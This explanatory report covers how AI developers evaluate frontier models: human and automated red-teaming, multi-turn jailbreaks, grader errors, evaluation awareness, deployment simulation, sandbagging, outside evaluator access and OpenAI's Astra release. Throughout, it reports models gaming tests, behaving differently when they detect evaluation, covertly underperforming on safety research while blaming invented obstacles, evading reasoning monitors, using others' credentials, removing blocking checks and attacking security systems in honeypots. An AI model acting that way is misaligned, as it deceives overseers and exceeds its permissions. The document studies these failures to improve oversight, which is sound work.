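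Users chose their own methods, so this was not an experiment, and people who can write an automated attack may also be better attackers. Automated sessions also made far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8 for manual ones. If each attempt independently had the overall success rate of about 2%, a session of 8 attempts would succeed 15% of the time and a session of 472 almost always. The researchers also used the number of attempts to classify sessions, so someone who gave up after three tries usually counted as a manual failure. More than half of the "automated" cases combined automation with work by hand. These mixed cases succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pure automation, perhaps because people turned to automation after a challenge had proved difficult.

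Still, automation found solutions that people missed. On one challenge, 56% of the users who automated succeeded and nobody working by hand did, though only 33 people tried it and about half of them used automation. When people did succeed by hand, they were usually several times faster, though this is partly because people rarely automate easy challenges.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for human testers. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences, using several automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In the scenarios where they compared people with a fixed set of attacks, people succeeded in all of them and the fixed attacks in none.

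Automated attacks that adapted to the defence did much better than fixed ones, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For two of the defences, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an automated search exceeded 95%. Human participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of the two and 178 on the other. Whether the attacks adapt therefore seems to matter more than whether a person or a model adapts them, and a checkpoint that resists every attack in a fixed set may still fail against others.

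One adaptive automated method that Nasr and colleagues discuss takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a single short attack. They still consider human experts the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence, but note that people are expensive and vary in skill.

An earlier comparison may overstate human testers' current advantage. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported human success rates above 70% against defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit rates. The 537 human attacks took place over several turns, while the automated ones had only one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of human skill from that of a longer conversation. *CoFiBreak* shows that automated attackers can now use several turns effectively too, though it used different target models.

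*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that automated methods with access to a model's weights can find inputs that look unnatural but work very well, and that human testers often miss these. People have discovered some strategies that automated methods had not found and that worked on many models. A developer has the weights of every checkpoint, so it can search for unnatural inputs that most outside attackers could find only by trial and error.

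Automated red-teaming can also uncover misbehaviour during ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes "auditor agents" that change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch what it does and adapt. The agents found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A human tester might have found the same problems, but only by setting up and reading through many long tasks.

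### Conversations that escalate

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) makes recommendations on several of these problems. The company uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model makes harm more or less likely, as distinct from a test of a specific capability.

One recommendation is to test whole conversations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard reports that Anthropic tests for this by having one model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate,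 a model would fail about 18% of ten-reply conversations. The real rate could be higher, because an escalating user chooses each message to make a failure more likely.

Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). For Anthropic's models, the success rate rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, at about 8%.

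A developer can't predict how a model will do in conversation by multiplying its single-prompt score by a fixed number, because the change differs too much between models. The ranking of the best models is also uncertain. If Cisco divided its conversations equally, each model had about 93, and the 5-point difference between rates of 8% and 13% would have a standard error of 4.5 points.

Simulated users make these tests affordable, but they may not escalate as a determined person would. Anthropic advises developers to explain how simulated behaviour may differ from real behaviour and to check it against real use where possible. In Google DeepMind's persuasion study, the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

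### Why refusal rates mislead

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that counts refusals. Ryan quotes Anthropic's example of conversations about suicide, in which a model could score well by refusing to engage and still fail someone who needed support. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and withhold the operational details that would make harm easier. It therefore recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

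Suppose model A refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. A looks slightly safer if evaluators count only refusals of harmful requests, but it is much less useful to defenders. If A answered its two harmful requests with complete and accurate plans, while B answered its five with only vague or mistaken advice, B would be safer despite its lower refusal rate. Judging this requires someone who can tell whether a plausible plan would actually work.

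### Checking the grader

Automated red-teaming and most tests with free-text answers depend on a grader model. According to Business Standard, such graders may miss harmful information, or favour longer answers or answers from models made by the same company. A grader might also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Anthropic recommends calibrating graders against labels from human experts, reporting how well they agree, considering a grader model different from the one being tested, and reading a sample of transcripts by hand.

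An invented example shows why even a good grader needs checking. A checkpoint gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. The grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 670 answers, but only 180 of them, or 27%, are harmful. A developer that treated the flagged share as the rate of harm would report 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

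High agreement with experts can hide this problem. The grader agrees with experts on 9,490 of the 10,000 answers (94.9%), but a grader that never flagged anything would agree on 98%. So developers should report how often the grader misses harmful answers separately from how often it flags harmless ones.

False alarms also make it hard to compare checkpoints. If the next checkpoint gives half as many harmful answers, the grader will flag 90 of the 100 harmful answers and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so the total will fall only from 670 to 585. If the new checkpoint also writes longer answers, and this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%, the total will be 684, and the safer checkpoint will look slightly worse than the previous one.

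Evaluators can correct for the grader's errors if they know how common they are:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%, which is the correct harmful share. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If evaluators believed that rate was 4%, they would calculate a harmful share of 3.1%, and if they believed it was 6%, they would calculate 0.8%. If experts estimated the false-positive rate from 200 harmless answers, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, which is too large for the formula to be of much use.

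It is better to have experts read some of the flagged answers. By reading a random 100 of the 670, they could estimate the share that are harmful with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. They also need to read some answers that the grader didn't flag, which takes more work. A random sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain only about one of the 20 harmful answers the grader missed, on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

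Grading errors do more damage inside a red-teaming loop, because the proposer learns from them. Suppose 1% of early attacks succeed and the grader has the same error rates as before. Out of 1,000 attacks, it will reward about 9 successes and 50 failures, so roughly 85% of the rewards are mistakes. The proposer may then learn to produce responses that the grader wrongly counts as successes. Nasr and colleagues guarded against this by manually verifying all their attacks.

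### The limits of human testing

Human testers may miss rare failures because they make too few attempts. If a model fails in one conversation out of 1,000, ten testers who each hold 20 conversations have only an 18% chance of seeing the failure. An automated test with 10,000 similar conversations would almost certainly find it. Automation loses this advantage if the failure happens only in situations that the test never creates.

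Experts also disagree. Two chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help 3 out of 4, while a third rated it 0. Averaging such scores hides whether the experts asked for different things, received answers of different quality, or judged the same answer differently. A developer can separate these explanations by having all the experts rate the same transcripts without seeing one another's scores. A grader calibrated against only one of the three chemists would reproduce that person's standards.

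Fatigue and boredom limit how long people can search or read carefully. One automated session in the study by Mulla and colleagues succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. Checking is tiring too, since an expert who spent two minutes on each of the 670 flagged answers in the example would need more than 22 hours. Developers can look for lapses by showing the expert some answers twice and comparing the ratings.

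Short access periods add to these problems because testers need time to learn how a model behaves. Some developers are now giving outside testers longer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected training checkpoints. Four months is long enough to follow a model through much of its training, but no company could arrange a placement that long separately for every checkpoint.

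### How to divide the work

Developers should run fixed tests on every checkpoint they assess. Automated red-teaming is more useful on selected checkpoints, especially after training has changed a model's behaviour or given it new tools. During reinforcement learning, developers can also monitor how the model behaves on its ordinary training tasks. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses this to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run.

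Experts' time is best spent judging what software can't yet score, such as whether a biological plan would work or whether a new attack matters outside the test. During tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, experts noticed that the browser the model had broken into lacked some of the protections in the public release.

The methods also work better together. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an automated system that succeeded 75% of the time with attacks designed by people and 78% of the time with attacks proposed by a model. The paper gives two different figures for the success rate with both, 82% and 86%. The gain is modest, but it supports having people contribute new ideas for automation to explore.

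Evaluators can also turn a problem found by a human tester into a regression test, which automatically checks whether the problem has returned. They first reproduce the failure, and an expert decides how serious it is and what a good response would be. A model can then write variations with different wording, topics and conversation lengths, and the expert checks a sample of them. OpenAI already does something similar with its auditor agents' findings, which it validates and turns into fixed tests when they reveal a gap.

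One passing run doesn't show that the problem is gone. If the original failure happened in only 5% of attempts, an unchanged model would pass a single test 95% of the time. Developers would need to run 59 independent attempts without a failure to bring the chance of an unchanged model passing them all below 5%. As with assurance tests, they should also keep some of the variations out of training.

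New human testers should explore the model before they see these results. Testers who start with a list of past failures may spend their limited time finding more of the same.

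## What can make a test result wrong, and who outside the company can check it?

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong result. Testers may fail to bring out the model's full ability, or may test a version that differs from the one people use. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently, or do less than it could. Some of these errors make a model look safer than it is and others make it look more dangerous, so a developer needs to know which effect each one has before choosing a margin for error.

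### Weak elicitation

If testers use poor prompts or tools, a capability score comes out too low, never too high, so it is a lower bound on what the model can do. The gap between the score and the model's actual ability can be large enough to change a decision. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on laboratory questions were above OpenAI's alarm level only after they were corrected for refusals.

A second team can establish a minimum for how much ability the first team missed, though no test can show how much is still hidden. If one team gets a checkpoint to score 40% and another team, working separately, gets it to score 52%, the first team understated the model's ability by at least 12 percentage points. A third team might do even better. A developer that repeated this exercise on several models would have some evidence for the size of its safety margin. It would have to keep repeating the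 exercise because better scaffolds can get more out of an old model.

In alignment tests, a model can look well behaved because weak elicitation left it unable to misbehave. Suppose poor tools keep an agent from finding a password in 60 of 100 runs, and it misuses the password in 8 of the other 40. Its misuse rate is 8% across all runs and 20% across the runs in which it had the opportunity. Evaluators should report both figures.

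Outside testers may also underestimate a model if they get only the public version, with its refusals switched on. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some third-party cyber tests therefore use models with lowered safeguards. This makes the tests riskier. Two of the company's testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the test's intended boundaries.

### Testing a different version from the one people use

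Early testing gives a developer time to act, but the results don't include the effects of any later training. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and indicated that assessors had worked with its o3 model at an early stage.

More training usually adds ability, so tests of an earlier checkpoint tend to understate what the released model can do. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated company network doubled between two checkpoints, though this may have been chance. Changing which requests a model refuses can also make safeguard results better or worse. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found that the two GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It then adjusted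 which high-risk requests they would refuse, so earlier safeguard results no longer describe the product.

Results can change even if the weights stay the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several GPT-5 models. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. This may be partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during that time.

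Developers can reduce this error by recording exactly what they tested, including the checkpoint and its instructions, tools and filters. They can then rerun a short set of tests on the version they release, and repeat the longer ones if the results differ by more than chance would explain. Outside testers can do some of this once the model is public, if the product's filters don't block the test.

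### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. On 3 December 2026 OpenAI wrote that more capable models are better at noticing signs that a setting is artificial. Newer models may therefore easily recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous generation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) described this ability as growing with every generation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card had already reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

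Anthropic's results support this. In its automated audits, an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being tested influenced one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

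Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave transcripts of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee it. For the simulated use in the table, GPT-5.2 replied to real users' messages without those users present.

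| Source of the transcripts | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting faults in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
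| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

On average, GPT-5.2 labelled 99.7% of the transcripts from the six conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of those from simulated use. The model could therefore tell the difference when asked, but this doesn't establish that it was thinking about being tested during the task. On the mathematics problems, it labelled nearly every transcript as a test but rarely reasoned about oversight. Recognising a test doesn't make a capability score less accurate if the model still tries its best.

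GPT-5.2 also mislabelled some real conversations as tests. In most of these, users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

### Which way awareness biases a result

A model can behave worse when it knows that someone is testing it, though most people would expect it to behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this for six of OpenAI's models by comparing a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar situations in real programming work. Infobae reports that every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

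The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for, since a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to ignore it. The models respected the warning in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material.

Hsu and Arnesen then tested this explanation experimentally. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or a false one shifted their performance substantially, in opposite directions. The evidence is limited because the real cases matched the test only roughly and six models are a small sample. But the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still help a developer compare models, even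 though its absolute scores were too pessimistic.

A model that recognises it is being tested can also look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a trial of Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

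To correct a result for awareness, a developer needs to know how often the model recognises the test and how much this changes its behaviour:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ is the rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and r₂ is the rate in the others. Suppose r₁ is 7% and r₂ is 34%, which would be Fable 5.2's rates if it recognised the honeypot only when told about it. If the model recognises 80% of test runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 12%. If it mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it misbehaves in 31% of real tasks. If r₁ and r₂ were equal, a would not affect the overall rate.

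cheema criticises Anthropic for leaving out the second half of this calculation. The company reported how often awareness influenced Mythos 5.2's choices, but offered little or no estimate of whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic can't get this from its existing transcripts simply by comparing the runs with and without awareness, because the most artificial scenarios may also be the most tempting ones. It could run the same scenarios with different statements about their purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

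### Replaying real conversations

Another way to reduce a model's awareness of being tested is to build tests from real conversations, a method Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Grader models then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as inventing the results of tools or producing hateful content. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is released, the same graders examine real conversations, so the developer can see how accurate the forecast was.

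OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

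Some errors were much larger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

A developer could have done about as well overall by assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The rates in the paper imply that this assumption would also have been off by a median factor of about 1.5, and by a factor of 5 or 6 at worst. Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the planned statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66).

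Simulation is more useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one. The rates of eleven kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, and simulation gave the better forecast for eight of them. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and simulation had forecast 198. The study also compared simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases, while the usual tests correctly predicted 7.

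The comparison with OpenAI's usual tests is weaker evidence than it was meant to be. The researchers registered their forecasts in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the results. Once they had seen the results, they corrected two mistakes that had both made simulation look better than it was. Simulation still forecast the frequency of disallowed content better than the usual tests did (p = 0.047), but the researchers acknowledge that this no longer counts as a confirmatory result.

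To find the cause of the largest errors, they also simulated GPT-5.4 using real conversations with the model. Most of the large errors remained, so the simulated environment contributed more to them than changes in what people asked. If the environment had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the simulation used different software from the live product to generate replies, and say that OpenAI has since fixed this.

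Agent sessions are harder to simulate because they depend on files and websites that keep changing, and letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When this model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge mistook its simulated sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI warned in December that inconsistencies in simulated responses can still reveal to a model that it is being tested.

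Deployment simulation can't replace tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The simulation also measures how a model responds to ordinary users, not to an attacker who chooses unusual requests and keeps trying.

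### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, like weak elicitation, lowers a capability score, but better tools may not correct it. The clearest recent measurement of similar behavior comes from safety research tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that Astra had added unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoned solutions that were working, and blamed obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. OpenAI then built a test of matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to improve capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria for the safety tasks and 16% for the others. The problem had not appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol.

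It is uncertain whether Astra did this deliberately. Marcus Williams, who also worked on deployment simulation, said that OpenAI had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits that explanation.

In either case, the capability score could mislead a developer who relies on it. If a model that could solve 22% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test underperformed by the same proportion as Astra, it would score just under 14% and pass in the earlier example, where the alarm level was 15%. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms on tests of this kind, but a model that is suspicious of safety research could well be suspicious of questions about viruses. Mowshowitz suggests possible sandbagging in his post on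 GPT-6.2 because some of its biology scores fell slightly. Chance or a change in what the model refuses could also explain a small fall.

Reading transcripts may not be enough to detect underperformance. In most of the sessions OpenAI examined, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, so transcripts may become less informative.

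To detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, evaluators can give a checkpoint the same technical problem with a harmless and a suspicious description and compare the scores. This works in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same skills, but less well in biology if the question itself is dangerous. Evaluators should also investigate if, across a series of checkpoints, scores on dangerous tasks fall while scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills rise. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model on a few correct solutions. A sudden large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, but the earlier low scores could have come from either sandbagging or ordinary weak elicitation.

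### What outside testers can check

A company that tests its own models has a stake in the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. How much outsiders can confirm depends on how much access they have.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and colleagues, January 2026) divides outside testers' access into access to the model, information about it, and time. It describes three levels. At the lowest, testers have "black-box" access, so they can send inputs and read outputs, and they get minimal information about the model. At the middle level, they have "grey-box" access, which also shows them some of what lies behind the outputs, and they get substantial information. At the highest,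 they have "white-box" access, which includes the model's weights and internal workings, and they get comprehensive information.

Testers with only black-box access can repeat a published test, but they may not be able to tell whether a model is refusing to answer or is unable to. SecureBio had this problem with models that refused many of its biology questions. Testers need a helpful-only version of the model, or permission to fine-tune it, to check properly for weak elicitation or sandbagging. They also need access to the model's internal states to look for unspoken evaluation awareness.

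Outside testers get different access from one exercise to the next. AISI has tested unreleased checkpoints, and some outside cyber testers get models with lowered safeguards. Information can matter as much as access to the model. For example, METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers with no special access can run similar simulations on public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated theirs with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Simulations using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour was 3.1 instead of 2.5,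 although this difference was not statistically significant.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Access and duration |
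|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
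| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety-case documents, for six weeks, with a longer study intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help monitor and debug it | Model internals, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

This access gives outsiders some of what they need to check for the errors described above. With checkpoints and transcripts from a training run, METR can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt at subversion, which matters because Astra's reasoning usually didn't reveal its underperformance. But the first four assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none is described as a check on whether OpenAI's cyber or biology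 tests bring out a model's full ability.

The agreements also give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz objects that they are short pilots, that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

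Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. The three are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. It says it has to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

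Independence also depends on what evaluators can publish. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may learn least about those models.

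Anthropic appears to have gone further on access. By the company's own account, a METR team has begun working with access similar to that of Anthropic employees. But Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report on the acceleration of the company's research, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of material they can't examine.

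## How do the results change decisions about training, internal use and release?

The company that built the model decides what to do about a test result, though outside evaluators can question the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written procedure for taking a result from the test team to senior executives, and in some cases to the board.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the test team sends its results to the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold and recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The first version of the framework, from 2023, gave the board the power to reverse the leaders' decisions.

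The safeguards that leaders have to approve depend on the model's capability level. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could create new routes. Both need adequate safeguards before release, but a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

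Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had reached a threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, adds that high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 procedure, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a governance body must review and approve the response plan. The policy gives three councils as examples, which cover artificial general intelligence safety, responsibility and safety, and trust and compliance. It doesn't rank them, so an outsider can't tell which council's refusal would be final.

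Outside testers supply evidence to all three companies, but these procedures give them no vote. OpenAI's leaders could release a model even if the advisory group unanimously opposed it, but the board would have a record of the group's advice to examine.

### Why "cannot rule out" is enough

Many capability tests are rule-out tests, on which a low score is good evidence that a model is below a threshold, but a high score only means the model needs closer study. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 5% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones get a low score on a test. About 2% of the low scorers would then be dangerous, compared with about 37% of the high scorers.

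| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 10 | 190 |
| Harmless models | 480 | 320 |
| Share that are dangerous | 2% | 37% |

A model with a high score has only a 37% chance of being dangerous, so the company can't claim that the model has crossed the threshold, but that chance is too large to ignore. If an unprotected dangerous model would do ten times as much damage as the safeguards cost, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If it would do a thousand times as much damage, they are worth having above 0.1%, and then even models with low scores need them. A company therefore needs a better test to justify going without safeguards when the possible harm is greater.

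For this reason, developers often add safeguards before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High level in biology. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

This approach has drawbacks. Once the best models score high on every rule-out test, developers can't rule out danger for any of them, so saying this about the latest model conveys little. A company that has already added the safeguards also has less reason to pay for the expensive studies that would settle the question. Weak tests can also make it too easy to rule out a danger, so outsiders need to know how thoroughly the company tested.

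The same standard doesn't work for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because nobody can rule out every way its safeguards might fail. OpenAI's framework instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves much more to the judgement of the company's leaders.

### Astra, from first finding to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. By then it had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments, and was still running benchmarks. OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and limits on the networks and tools the model could reach. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an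 agent, including in training and tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

The finding was not yet a Critical designation, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out. Some later coverage did not make this distinction. On 18 August OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had already determined the model presented a Critical risk. OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, 25 days after announcing the finding.

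By then OpenAI had been working under stricter controls for more than three weeks, so the designation changed little inside the company. It did not stop the release either. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September.

The safeguards had to cover two dangers. One was misuse by attackers. In tests with jailbreaks for cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt has an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. So OpenAI also uses classifiers that look for misuse, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk.

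The other danger was that Astra would carry out an attack without being asked. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on when they broke into Hugging Face, and built honeypots to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests simulating the benchmark, while Astra never did. This does not rule out rare attempts by Astra. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, for example, the true rate could be as high as 3%. Astra might also have recognised a test based on an incident that had been in the news. The honeypots did not measure other kinds of misbehaviour, such as the underperformance on safety research that OpenAI also found in Astra.

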